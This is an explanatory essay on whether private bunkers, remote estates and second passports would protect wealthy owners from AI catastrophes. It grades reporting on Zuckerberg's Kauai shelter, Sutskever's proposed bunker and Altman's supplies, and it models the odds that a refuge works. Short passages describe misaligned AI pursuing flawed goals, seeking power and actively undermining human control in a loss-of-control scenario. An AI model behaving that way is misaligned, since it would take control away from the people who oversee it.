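# Elite bunkers, private refuges and exit plans as protection against AI catastrophe

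## What is a private refuge supposed to do, and against which AI catastrophes?

A private refuge is any place or arrangement that its owner keeps in order to stay safe while the surrounding society fails. Examples include an underground shelter with its own air supply, a farmhouse on a distant island, and a second passport with money in a foreign bank. Since the 2010s, journalists have described such preparations among the rich of the American technology industry, including some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Owners now fear AI as well as war and pandemics. Their preparations raise the questions of whether any refuge would work against a catastrophe caused by AI, and whether a powerful person who owns a refuge will work less hard to prevent one.

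Scholars who study refuges usually mean ones that serve humanity rather than a single household. The philosopher Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, uses the word for a place designed to survive a global catastrophe and help with the recovery afterwards. He expects such places to cost a great deal per life saved, but thinks they may be worthwhile for the sake of future generations who might otherwise never exist. A private refuge only has to keep one household alive. That task is harder in one respect, because a private refuge fails if the staff survive but the owner does not, while a refuge for humanity would still have succeeded.

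### Five kinds of refuge

The simplest kind of refuge is the bolt-hole, a remote house or estate to flee to, which isn't necessarily fortified and protects its owner mostly by distance. Evan Osnos, a New Yorker staff writer who had interviewed rich survivalists for the magazine, described one in an early 2017 radio interview, Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. A former Facebook employee had bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest and brought in generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition.

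A bunker is a reinforced, usually underground shelter with its own air, power, water and food. Osnos spent a night in the Survival Condo Project, a 1961 Kansas missile silo that the developer Larry Hall had converted for about $20 million. Hall charged about $3 million for an apartment. The stored food and fuel could support 75 people, and Hall told Osnos that fish tanks, hydroponic vegetables and wind turbines would then sustain the shelter indefinitely, though this has not been tested. People wanted cheaper versions well before the current interest in AI. According to Beckstead, by November 2012 the shelter company Vivos had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places and had finished one site.

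A guarded compound is an estate with fences and cameras, and its paid security staff provide most of the protection. It is often close enough to a city for the owner to live there all year. An owner who does so is already inside when trouble starts, but depends on employees.

Second citizenship with assets abroad instead lets the owner move to a different society. This assumes that the failure is local and that the other country will still function and admit the newcomer. Justin Kan, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, told Osnos about a call from a friend at a hedge fund after the 2016 American election. The friend argued that if Donald Trump turned out to be a dictator, the expected value of a home overseas (its worth multiplied by the chance of needing it) would be very high.

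The last kind of refuge is an off-world settlement, such as the one Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wants to build on Mars. This kind of design has some academic support. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argue that the best refuges are completely isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space, because isolation keeps out both the catastrophe and outside survivors. They suggest limiting the enormous cost by attaching refuges to space missions that would fly anyway. An off-world settlement is hardly private, though, since it needs a whole community to run it.

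Owners combine these into what is usually called an exit plan, which covers everything from the aircraft and the passport to the house at the destination.

### From fallout shelters to Silicon Valley

In the 1950s the American government encouraged households to prepare for nuclear war, and the home fallout shelter became the model of private protection. In 1961 it set off a national argument about who deserved to be saved. Switzerland took a public approach, with a 1978 law that requires residential buildings to include a shelter or the builder to pay a fee. By 1986, according to a figure Beckstead cites, the country had blast shelters for more than 85 per cent of its citizens. Both the public and private shelters were built against a hazard that fades with time and does not pursue the people sheltering from it.

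The survivalists of the 1970s instead feared economic collapse and the looting that might follow. Harry Browne, an investment writer, had begun giving seminars on surviving a monetary collapse in 1967, with an architect, Don Stephens, advising on how to build a remote retreat. The oil shock and inflation followed. Kurt Saxon's newsletter *The Survivor*, launched in 1975, urged readers to set up fortified enclaves against bands of looters from the cities. Howard Ruff's *How to Prosper During the Coming Bad Years*, a best-seller in 1979, recommended thinly populated farming country. A common rule of thumb put the retreat more than one tank of petrol away from any large city. Because the danger was now other people, survivalists also stocked guns and considered lines of sight. Mel Tappan, who published the movement's best-known newsletter and recommended south-western Oregon, complained that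 too many doctors and lawyers had followed his advice and not enough plumbers, electricians or carpenters.

Nuclear war returned as the main fear in the early 1980s, followed by the Y2K computer bug in 1999. Osnos found that the government's failures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 persuaded many people that they would have to protect themselves. By the 2010s the idea had reached technology executives and hedge-fund managers, some of them on the political left. They paid less attention to what might start a collapse than to its aftermath. In Osnos's account, AI appears mainly as a cause of unemployment and of anger at the people responsible for it. Osnos says little about the possibility that an AI system might itself be the adversary.

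### Four catastrophes, sorted for a refuge owner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Artificial superintelligence is more capable still. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it as systems that match or substantially exceed the highest human performance across important domains, but notes that neither academia nor industry has fully agreed on a definition. Some of the catastrophes below could happen before AI reaches either threshold.

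A misaligned AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how a system may pursue a flawed stand-in for its real objective to an extreme, or how its goals may drift as its surroundings change. Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile to anyone, because power is useful for many aims.

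Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks by cause into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. These categories help with prevention, but someone choosing a refuge needs to know how fast a catastrophe would arrive, how long it would last, and whether it would involve an adversary that seeks people out.

| Scenario | Onset | Duration | Does the threat seek people out? |
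|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Slow, with no clear start | Years, perhaps permanent | Not in itself, though angry crowds might |
| Power seizure | Anything from days to years | As long as the new rulers last | Yes, people direct it |
| Infrastructure collapse | Sudden | Weeks to years | No, though looters might |
| Hostile AI | Sudden or gradual | Possibly without end | Possibly |

Mass unemployment here means AI displacing workers faster than new jobs appear, and its likelihood is disputed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies. It also reports that early studies found no effect on overall employment, though employment fell for early-career workers in exposed occupations. Some economists expect new work to replace the old. Others argue that AI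 that outperforms people at nearly everything would permanently lower wages and employment. Bengio and colleagues expect the evidence to emerge gradually, which would make it hard to tell when to leave for a refuge.

In a power seizure, a person or small group uses AI to take control of a state or society, for example through the mass surveillance and censorship that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss under malicious use. Whoever seizes power has reasons to look for particular people, and the rich and well connected would usually be early targets. Beckstead leaves totalitarian regimes out of his analysis, partly because he thinks refuges would do little about them. The same reasoning applies to private bunkers, although a passport might help their owners escape.

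Infrastructure collapse is a long failure of electricity, communications, finance, water or supply chains. One chief executive told Osnos that the food in shops depends on satellite navigation, which depends to some degree on the internet, which depends on the system that translates site names into addresses. AI adds to the danger because it can find weaknesses in software. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real programs, though they are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A blackout caused by an attack on the power grid would affect everyone alike.

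Hostile AI is the hardest to define. "Hostile" here refers to the effect on people, not to an emotion, and researchers use the term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies that term both to AI systems that actively undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals and to a passive version, in which people gradually cede control. An active takeover could target people who resist, but the passive version may involve no attack and therefore no clear moment to go to a shelter. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas.

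One of the four catastrophes can also lead to another. Mass unemployment might cause unrest that helps someone seize power, and a hostile AI system might begin by attacking the grid, so an owner who prepares for one may face another.

### What has to go right

Beckstead calls building a refuge a bet on several things at once: that a catastrophe happens, that the people inside survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover in ways that people outside could not. If any of them fails, the distinctive case for building goes with it. The bet of a private owner has the same structure but different terms. Once the catastrophe has come, five things must hold:

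1. The owner gets there in time.
2. The threat cannot enter.
3. Supplies and machinery last.
4. The owner keeps control of the place.
5. The crisis ends and leaves a world to return to.

Even an owner with a private aircraft may not reach a refuge in time. Beckstead notes that a warning of incoming missiles might leave too little time to get inside the American government's own bunkers. Baum and colleagues would solve this by keeping people in the refuge continuously, which few owners would accept. The survivalists Osnos interviewed expected social order to erode slowly and said they would fly out once they no longer felt safe. That is reasonable for mass unemployment but much less so for a sudden collapse, when navigation and fuel supplies may fail together. In a slow crisis, leaving early also means abandoning a company, and perhaps a position of influence over the crisis, because of a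 warning that may prove false.

How a refuge keeps a threat out depends on the threat. A sealed door stops fallout, but against people Baum and colleagues rely on isolation and secrecy, and secrecy is hard to keep. The American government hid a bunker for members of Congress beneath the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. Private builders also have contractors and neighbours who could reveal a site, and they have no power to classify information about it.

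Supplies and machinery limit how long people can stay in a refuge. Beckstead found that government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food, although one manufacturer advertised protection for up to five years. He discusses a hypothetical weapon that would spread radioactive cobalt, which takes 5.26 years to lose half its radioactivity. About 88 per cent of the cobalt would remain when a year's food ran out. Pumps and filters also wear out, and an underground refuge overheats unless something carries its waste heat into the surrounding rock, groundwater or ice.

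Control is the condition that scholars have least reason to discuss. In the summary of their paper, Baum and colleagues list ten qualities of a good refuge, including how pleasant it is to live in, but none concerns who gives the orders. Who gives them hardly matters for humanity's purposes, but it matters a great deal to an owner, because ownership depends on courts and police, wages depend on banks, and a refuge is built on the assumption that all of these may fail.

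Finally, a refuge works only if the crisis ends. Baum and colleagues want a refuge to monitor the outside world so that its occupants can tell when to leave, which assumes that leaving will eventually be safe. Beckstead writes that refuges do not address catastrophes with permanent effects on the environment. Some AI catastrophes may also be permanent. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily cause extinction, but its outcome would be locked in indefinitely.

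Because all five conditions must hold, the chances multiply. Suppose that each holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Then

P(owner is saved) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

The five probabilities multiply, so five fairly good chances give a poor overall chance. An overall chance of 0.8 would require a probability of about 0.96 for each condition. The overall chance also can't exceed the smallest of the five. If the crisis has only a 0.1 chance of ending, an owner with perfect walls, stores, transport and staff still has a 0.1 chance, and spending money on a thicker door would not raise it.

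These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the five probabilities. The conditions are also not independent. A short crisis makes it more likely that the food lasts, that the guards stay loyal and that there is a world to return to. Those conditions therefore tend to hold or fail together, which raises the chance that all five hold above the product of their probabilities. Other conditions conflict, because a more remote and secret refuge is harder to reach in a hurry. With each condition at 0.8, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on how they are linked. The links and the probabilities change from one scenario to the next, so a bunker that is a sensible precaution against a blackout can be close to useless against a government that knows where it is.

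## What have technology billionaires actually bought, built and said?

Stories about billionaires' bunkers often mix building plans, interview quotes and gossip, so each claim needs a grade. A claim is documented if official records, building plans or the owner's own words support it. It is reported if a named journalist relies on sources that outsiders can't check. Some owners have denied such reports. The rest is rumour, with no record or identifiable witness behind it. Mark Zuckerberg's estate has attracted claims of all these kinds.

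### Zuckerberg's shelter and basements

Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops its own AI models, reportedly began work on Koʻolau Ranch, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, in 2014. In December 2023 WIRED published an investigation of the ranch based on planning documents and interviews with workers. According to a summary in Fortune (2024), the plans cover more than a dozen buildings with at least 30 bedrooms, including two mansions with 57,000 square feet of floor space. A tunnel joins the mansions and branches off to an underground shelter with a living space, a mechanical room and an escape hatch. According to Smith (2024), the 5,000-square-foot shelter has its own energy and food supplies and what appeared to WIRED to be a blast-resistant door. The plans also include a water tank 55 feet across and 18 feet high, which would hold about 1.2 million litres.

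Zuckerberg has confirmed that the shelter exists but denied that it is for doomsday. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him about it in December 2024, he called it "just like a little shelter" and compared it to a basement. In a longer version of the exchange in HuffPost's *Mark Zuckerberg Downplays 'Doomsday Bunker' In Hawaii As A 'Little Shelter'*, he also called it a "hurricane shelter or whatever" and complained that people had taken the whole ranch for a doomsday bunker. The shelter's purpose isn't clear from the plans, because stored food and a generator could be useful after a hurricane, which is a real threat in Hawaii, or in a longer emergency.

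The shelter's size is also disputed. Ron Hubbard, who runs the Texas bunker maker Atlas Survival Shelters, says he designed it. In Fakti's *The Underground Property Market*, he puts its size at around 186 square metres (about 2,000 square feet) and its cost at about $2 million, and rejects reports of $53 million. He says the construction documents list it as a "storm shelter", a common practice because some places rarely permit anything described as a military shelter. If he is right, the label is weak evidence of the shelter's purpose. Hubbard gains from having a famous client, but a bunker seller would normally prefer to quote a higher price, so his low figure deserves some weight. The conflicting sizes may also measure different things, such as the sealed rooms alone and the whole underground space.

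Secrecy at the Kauai site led to the wilder claims about it. Almost everyone working there had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and sources told WIRED that workers from one crew could not talk to those from another. The rumour that Zuckerberg was building "a vast underground city" began as a guess by some of these workers, each of whom knew only part of the project.

Zuckerberg has bought 11 properties in one neighbourhood of Palo Alto, California, for a reported $110 million. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* (2025) describes a 7,000-square-foot underground space beneath them. According to the New York Times, the building permits refer to basements, though some neighbours call the space a bunker or a billionaire's bat cave. The BBC mentions no blast door or food store there. The purchases and basements are well supported, but so far the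 description of the space as a bunker comes only from neighbours.

### Thiel in New Zealand and Altman's supplies

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, has New Zealand citizenship, which journalists revealed in 2017. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, writes that Thiel owns a massive property there and intends to flee to it if society collapses. His citizenship is documented, but his intention is harder to confirm. Thiel also sought permission for a lodge near Wanaka, on the South Island, but the authorities refused it in August 2022 because of its effect on the environment. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, no one has firmly established that he has a vast secret underground complex.

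The best evidence that Thiel's house in New Zealand might serve as a refuge comes from Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2016 he told the New Yorker that his backup plan in a pandemic was to fly there with Thiel (quoted in SFist, 2016). He also said he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli military gas masks, and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to.

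Altman himself described his supplies in 2016. He first said that, after a Dutch laboratory had made bird flu far more contagious, the chance of someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus within twenty years was no longer zero. He then mentioned "A.I. that attacks us" and nuclear war over scarce resources. The supplies he listed suit a pandemic or nuclear war much better than an AI attack. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, antibiotics treat infections, and a gas mask filters air. He did not say in that passage how any of them would help against an AI system.

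### Sutskever's bunker

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, described the best-known bunker in the AI industry to colleagues in the summer of 2023. Nobody has reported any construction work on it. The account comes from the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*. The Atlantic published an excerpt, and the technology news site Slashdot reproduces the relevant part.

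Sutskever was laying out a plan for the future to a group of new researchers when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of the researchers interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied. He said that governments all over the world would badly want such a powerful technology, and that the core scientists working on it would need protection. He added that going into the bunker would of course be optional.

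Hao learned of the exchange from a researcher who was in the room. Two other sources confirmed to her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, so the researcher is unlikely to have misunderstood a joke. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment outside normal working hours and got no response. The story is well sourced, but Sutskever has neither confirmed nor denied it in these accounts. The word "planned" in the headline is stronger than the evidence, since the excerpt mentions no site, budget or design. The BBC notes that it is unclear whom Sutskever meant by "we".

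In the story, Sutskever feared that once AGI existed, governments would try to steal or seize it, along with the people who understood it. His bunker was a precaution against this struggle for power, and he didn't claim that it would keep out a hostile AI system. It would also have sheltered a company's staff rather than a private household.

The researcher who had interrupted him told Hao that some people at OpenAI, Sutskever among them, believed building AGI would bring about "literally a rapture", the moment when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. Hao describes Sutskever at the time as both more excited and more afraid than he had ever been. The rapture explanation is a colleague's interpretation of his state of mind, though, and doesn't replace the practical reason Sutskever himself gave.

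### Hoffman's guess, and some smaller preparations

The most repeated statistic on the subject is a guess by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Osnos (2017) asked him what share of his fellow Silicon Valley billionaires had acquired some level of "apocalypse insurance", meaning a hideaway in the United States or abroad, and he answered "fifty-plus per cent". He immediately added that this ran parallel with the decision to buy a vacation home, and that people's motives are complex and an owner can tell himself the house is also a safety blanket.

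Hoffman was well connected, but his figure is a guess he made in 2017 about a small group of people, and it counts holiday homes. He did not say how many billionaires he had in mind or how many had told him about their plans. In the BBC's version, about half of the super-wealthy have such insurance, which extends the guess far beyond Silicon Valley and does not mention that it counts holiday homes.

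Hoffman also told the New Yorker that buying a house in New Zealand was "kind of a wink, wink, say no more". Once a newcomer had given the secret handshake, he said, someone would mention a broker who sold old missile silos. NZEdge's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* sets this beside a luxury estate agent's remark to CNN that none of his clients say they are preparing for the end of the world. The agent's experience would be the same whether his clients were hiding such plans, as Hoffman suggests, or simply buying nice houses.

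Several less wealthy people have described their preparations openly, and Quartz lists some of them from Osnos's reporting. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, had laser eye surgery because he expected glasses to be hard to find in a collapse. Marvin Liao, a partner at a venture-capital firm, bought weapons and took archery classes. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook employee, had a refuge on an island.

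Martín Varsavsky, an Argentine-Spanish technology entrepreneur, has been the most specific about when he would leave. According to El Cronista's *El millonario argentino que tiene un refugio contra el fin del mundo*, he and five other businessmen bought Wamani, a 32,000-hectare ranch at the foot of the Andes, in December 2023. It has prefabricated houses, geodesic domes, solar panels and an airstrip. Varsavsky told the Financial Times that he and his wife had agreed to be there the day after China took Taiwan or Russia took the Baltic states. He is also considering running AI models on solar-powered computers at the ranch, so that residents could use them in a crisis without depending on the global internet. Wamani has no underground bunker, according to El Cronista's *Visa de la tranquilidad*, and it is also a tourism business. Wind sometimes keeps people indoors, and water may become scarce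 as snowfall in the Andes changes.

Claims that other famous billionaires have bunkers are rumours. Smith repeats the New York Post's claims that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has underground areas beneath all his homes and that Elon Musk has also built a shelter, but cites no document or witness for either. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns property on Indian Creek, a heavily guarded island in Miami nicknamed "Billionaire Bunker" for its security. NDTV notes that there is no credible evidence of an underground shelter there.

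### How old quotations and fiction became evidence

On 27 November 2026 the German magazine Der Spiegel put technology billionaires on its cover. Главком's Ukrainian account of the issue, *Технологічні мільярдери створюють новий світовий порядок*, translates the cover line as "dictators of artificial intelligence". The Swedish site Omni, in *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång*, quotes the magazine describing the billionaires as a handful of cowboys from America's wild tech West who are preparing for a possible end of civilisation.

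Much of the material was old. The Russian site Life.ru, in *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису*, lists the Kauai ranch, Thiel's foreign property and Altman's supplies, and correctly dates Altman's list to 2016. But another Russian outlet, РБК, in *Техномиллиардеры Цукерберг, Альтман и Маск готовятся к возможному концу цивилизации из-за ИИ* (2026), summarised the same Spiegel article as if Altman were stocking up on weapons, gold and medicine now, and its headline gives AI as the reason. Harrison Dupré had also linked the stockpile to AI a year earlier, when she wrote that Altman could turn to it in the event of "AI-inflicted armageddon". In 2016 Altman had mentioned AI as one danger among several, and the only event he tied to a particular plan was a pandemic.

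In the trailer for Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial*, Andrew Garfield, playing Altman, walks through what looks like a doomsday shelter with weapons behind glass. NDTV found no credible public evidence that Altman owns the bunker in the film, though it ended its article by saying that nobody could dismiss his real guns and gas masks as exaggeration. Altman did have guns and gas masks in 2016, but that doesn't show that the bunker is real.

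AI-generated images make it harder to tell what is real. *Бункеры, запасы еды и противогазы*, published by 24 Канал, reports that short videos of people burying buses and shipping containers and turning them into luxurious hiding places have become popular on TikTok, and that a significant part of them were made with AI. Life.ru illustrated its account of the Spiegel article with an image its staff made with ChatGPT.

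### What the owners said they were afraid of

| Person | Arrangement | Stated fear or purpose | Did he mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (2016) | Supplies and land in Big Sur | A synthetic virus, an AI attack, nuclear war | Yes, as one of three dangers |
| Sutskever (2023) | Proposed bunker for OpenAI's scientists | Governments that want AGI | Yes, as the thing they would want |
| Zuckerberg (2024) | Shelter on Kauai | Hurricanes | No |
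| Varsavsky (2026) | Ranch in Argentina | War over Taiwan or the Baltic states | Only as useful equipment |

Of these four, only Altman named an AI system as a possible attacker, and his supplies don't suit that danger. Osnos had found a more common worry about AI, that lost jobs would turn people against Silicon Valley. Hoffman said he had heard this "from a bunch of people", who wondered whether the country would turn against the wealthy or against innovation, and whether civil disorder would follow. A remote house makes at least some sense as a response to unrest.

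Owners may not tell journalists all their reasons. If the head of an AI company said he was building a shelter because of his own products, regulators and customers would ask questions, so hurricanes and pandemics are easier to give as reasons. These statements therefore don't rule out AI as a factor in private decisions, but a purchase doesn't prove that a buyer who gave another reason was worried about AI.

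Privacy and crime also explain much of what billionaires have built. A six-foot wall and strict non-disclosure agreements are useful to a celebrity even if no catastrophe comes. Vesti.bg's *Оцеляването на най-богатите* reports that clients of John and Eva Harris, whose company Fortified Estates builds hidden armoured rooms in expensive American homes, worry less about nuclear war than about coordinated armed robberies.

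Some wealthy people oppose such preparations. Max Levchin, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, told Osnos that preparing for survival was a moral miscalculation, according to a discussion of *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017). When people at parties say they fear the pitchforks, he asks how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. He wanted them to invest in solutions instead of escape because he saw the income gap as the real problem.

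### Luxury and power

Much of these estates looks like ordinary luxury. The Kauai plans include eleven treehouses linked by rope bridges, a gym, a sauna and a tennis court. Zuckerberg hopes to produce the best beef in the world on the ranch, and its cattle operation also involves macadamia nuts and beer, according to The Express Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg clarifies rumors about underground bunker in Hawaii*. Even at the larger reported size of 5,000 square feet, the shelter has less than a tenth of the floor area of the two mansions. At Hubbard's figure of $2 million, it cost less than one per cent of the roughly $270 million that Smith gives for the compound, which suggests that surviving a catastrophe was not the only aim.

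A bunker can be a luxury. According to Vesti.bg, Tristan Tate, an online influencer and customer of Hubbard's, joked on a podcast about installing stripper poles. Hubbard added them to the plans, and Tate laughed and decided to put gym equipment there.

Der Spiegel focuses more on power. Robert Reich, a former American labour secretary, told the magazine that the United States was moving towards economic autocracy as wealth and power concentrated among its richest entrepreneurs. Omni's summary discusses Zuckerberg's ranch alongside California Forever, a planned city for 400,000 people in Solano County that it attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen. A city of that size could give its founders influence over land, housing and local government, though it would be a poor place to hide. Life.ru also includes Starbase, the Texas town that has grown up around Musk's rocket site, and his plans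 for Mars. On Kauai, some residents objected that Zuckerberg's project relied on legal and political manoeuvres that disregarded the public interest.

An estate can serve as both a power base and a refuge, but the two uses can conflict. The owner's influence operates through courts, markets and elections, so a power base is valuable while those still work, and a refuge becomes valuable when they stop working. An owner who wants influence over the neighbours has reason to be visible and present, whereas one who wants to hide from a crisis would do better somewhere obscure. If an owner mostly uses the land to gain influence in normal times, the purchase is very weak evidence that they expect a collapse.

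### What the bunker sellers claim

Companies that sell shelters supply much of the evidence that fear is growing, and they profit when people believe it. In February 2024 Hubbard described a "buying frenzy", which he attributed to global tensions and Zuckerberg's ranch. Robert Vicino, the founder of Vivos, also said that Zuckerberg's example was influencing other rich people. Late that year Hubbard told the Associated Press that COVID lockdowns, the invasion of Ukraine and the war between Israel and Hamas had driven his sales. He said that his phone rang nonstop after Russia first fired a new hypersonic missile at Ukraine, and that four callers bought bunkers in one day, Fortune (2024) reported in December. By 2026 he was also citing the war with Iran, illegal immigration and AI.

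Each of these events may well have brought Hubbard more calls, but a seller who can link any news to higher demand is a poor source on which danger customers fear most. His description of his clients also fits badly with the idea that his sales reflect panic in Silicon Valley. He told Vesti.bg that 99 per cent of them are practising Christians and that he very rarely sells to anyone on the left.

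Most of the sellers cite inquiries, which are free to make. The head of Bunker Building Consulting, a Massachusetts firm, told Newsweek that interest had risen sharply but admitted that he had not quantified the increase, according to the Bulgarian summary in Vesti.bg's *ИИ, войни и масови безредици*. Hubbard reportedly said that inquiries rose "tenfold" after the war with Iran began, without giving a starting number. Dante Vicino, the executive director of Vivos, told Newsweek that inquiries had risen markedly in recent months.

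In November 2026, after a run of cyberattacks and outages and a nationwide halt to flights that lasted more than four hours, *Outages spark demand for homes with bunkers* (Curran and Cameron, 2026) quoted Jonathan Rawles on a "surge in interest". Rawles co-founded Survival Realty, a website that sells remote properties. The article doesn't report how many homes were sold. In the same month, Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that friends had asked him whether to build a bunker or stock up on food, and that he had told them no. He said the government saw no crisis coming, though he had his own reasons to sound calm.

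Prices and capacity are a better guide to the size of the bunker trade than inquiries. El Balad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي وحرب إيران.. لماذا يُجهّز الأثرياء ملاجئ يوم القيامة؟*, citing the same Newsweek article, reports that Vivos offers places in a Cold War shelter in Indiana for 80 people at $50,000 each, with discounts for people who have useful skills. Selling every place at full price would bring in $4 million. Fakti reports that Atlas had more than 50 bunkers under construction at once at an average price of about $500,000, so its work in progress was worth roughly $25 million. The Virginia firm Hardened Structures claims to have projects worth $100 million under way. Together these come to about $129 million, less than half the value of Zuckerberg's ranch. The sum is crude because it leaves out many companies and relies on the sellers' own numbers, but it suggests a fairly small trade that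 gets a great deal of press.

Naomi Corbi, chief operating officer of the security firm SAFE (Strategically Armored & Fortified Environments), told Newsweek that clients often name three or four worries in a single conversation, such as Iran, the power grid, unrest and another pandemic. She said AI now comes up much more often and acts as a catalyst for the existing dangers of cyberattack and physical violence. SAFE advertises shelters for billionaires, so Corbi has a financial interest in emphasizing these dangers, but her description matches the owners' own statements, in which AI usually appears alongside older fears or as something that makes them worse.

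### What the price shows about belief

People often argue that the rich must expect a catastrophe because they spend so much on refuges. The argument is weak once the spending is measured against what they own. Fortune (2026) values the Kauai property at $300 million and puts Zuckerberg's land there at more than 2,300 acres, after he quietly added about 1,000. His fortune rises and falls with Meta's share price, so suppose a round $200 billion. Then

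$300 million ÷ $200 billion = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent.

For a household with $100,000 in savings, the same share is $150. The shelter alone would be equivalent to $1 at Hubbard's price of $2 million, or about $27 at the $53 million he disputes. If the fortune were $150 billion, the $150 would rise to $200, and at $250 billion it would fall to $120.

Varsavsky has committed a larger share of his wealth. El Cronista cites an estimate of $700 million for his fortune and about $10 million for the investment in Wamani so far. He owns half of the project, so if he paid half of the cost, he has spent about $5 million, or 0.7 per cent of his fortune. That is equivalent to about $700 for the household with $100,000. If that household bought one of Hubbard's cheapest shelters, for $20,000, it would spend a fifth of its savings, a far larger share than either man has committed.

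A rough calculation shows how little an owner needs to believe. Call the probability of a catastrophe p, the chance that the refuge then saves the owner q, and the share of his fortune that he would give up to survive v. Leaving aside any other use, a refuge that costs a share c of his fortune is worth buying when

p × q × v > c.

As an illustration, the chance of rescue, q, is 0.33 if five conditions each hold with probability 0.8. If the owner would give up half his fortune to live, v is 0.5. On these assumptions, the whole Kauai estate, for which c is 0.0015, is worth buying if p is above about 0.9 per cent. The shelter alone, at Hubbard's price, is worth buying if p is above about 0.006 per cent, or one in 16,500. For Varsavsky's stake in Wamani, p would have to be a little over 4 per cent.

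These thresholds are probably too high, because most people would give up more than half of a vast fortune to stay alive, and a ranch is also a place to live and an asset to sell. Someone who wanted the ranch anyway could buy it without fearing catastrophe. A buyer might therefore think that disaster is likely, or that it is very unlikely but the precaution is cheap.

The absence of a refuge is just as hard to interpret. In the formula, someone who thinks no shelter would work against a particular danger sets q at zero and buys nothing for that purpose, however large p is. A person who is quite sure that a hostile AI would kill everyone could therefore have no refuge, just like a person who has never worried about it.

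## Would a refuge protect its owner from mass unemployment and the unrest it might bring?

If AI put a large share of the workforce out of work, a rich owner could face burglary, riots, or an attack by someone who blames him personally. He would also face economic dangers, such as customers without wages to spend, falling share prices, new taxes, or a law confiscating property. Walls and guards help against the physical dangers, because an attacker has to come to a place they protect, but not against the economic ones.

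A common formula for the value of a company makes the economic danger easier to see:

V = (1 − t) × π ÷ (r − g)

Here π is yearly profit, t is any new tax on it, r is the yearly return that investors demand, and g is the rate at which profit grows. Suppose a company earns $10 billion, with no new tax, r at 8 per cent and g at 3 per cent. It is worth $200 billion. If unemployed customers stop buying and profit halves, its value drops to $100 billion. If profit holds steady but a new tax takes 30 per cent of it, the value drops to $140 billion. If the only change is that frightened investors demand 13 per cent, the value drops to $100 billion. The owner's spending on security would not change any of these results.

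Something like this happened to Meta's shares in 2022, for reasons unrelated to unemployment. According to Meta's figures for shareholders (2026), an investment worth $123 at the end of 2021 was worth $44 a year later, a fall of 64 per cent. In the same year the company spent $27.1 million on Zuckerberg's pay package, almost all of it for security and private flights. That spending did not prevent the fall, and it played no part in the investment's recovery to $130 by the end of 2023.

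Mass unemployment might not shrink the fortunes of people who own AI companies. If AI replaces workers, money that employers used to pay in wages becomes profit, and some of it goes to the suppliers of the AI. The owners could get richer as unemployment rises. The main economic threat to them would then be political, because voters without wages could push to tax them. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, included AI-specific taxes among the risks in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic also expected economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused. Companies list even remote risks in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic doesn't necessarily think such taxes are likely.

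A remote estate offers some economic protection, since its water, cattle and vegetables are useful regardless of stock prices. But land is among the easiest things to tax because nobody can move or hide it. Money abroad is harder for a government to reach, but the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and charges many rich people an exit tax when they give up their citizenship.

### Decades of comfort behind walls

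The best argument for private protection comes from countries where unemployment and inequality are already extreme. South Africa's official unemployment rate has been above 20 per cent for most of this century and passed 30 per cent in the early 2020s, and its income inequality is among the highest ever measured. Many well-off South Africans live in walled estates with cameras and pay companies to send armed guards when an alarm goes off. In the early 2020s the private security regulator counted more than half a million active guards, while the police service employed roughly 180,000 people, including office staff.

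For decades, rich households have kept their homes and businesses and sent their children to good schools under these conditions, with a third of the workforce unemployed. An American billionaire could presumably do the same without moving to an island.

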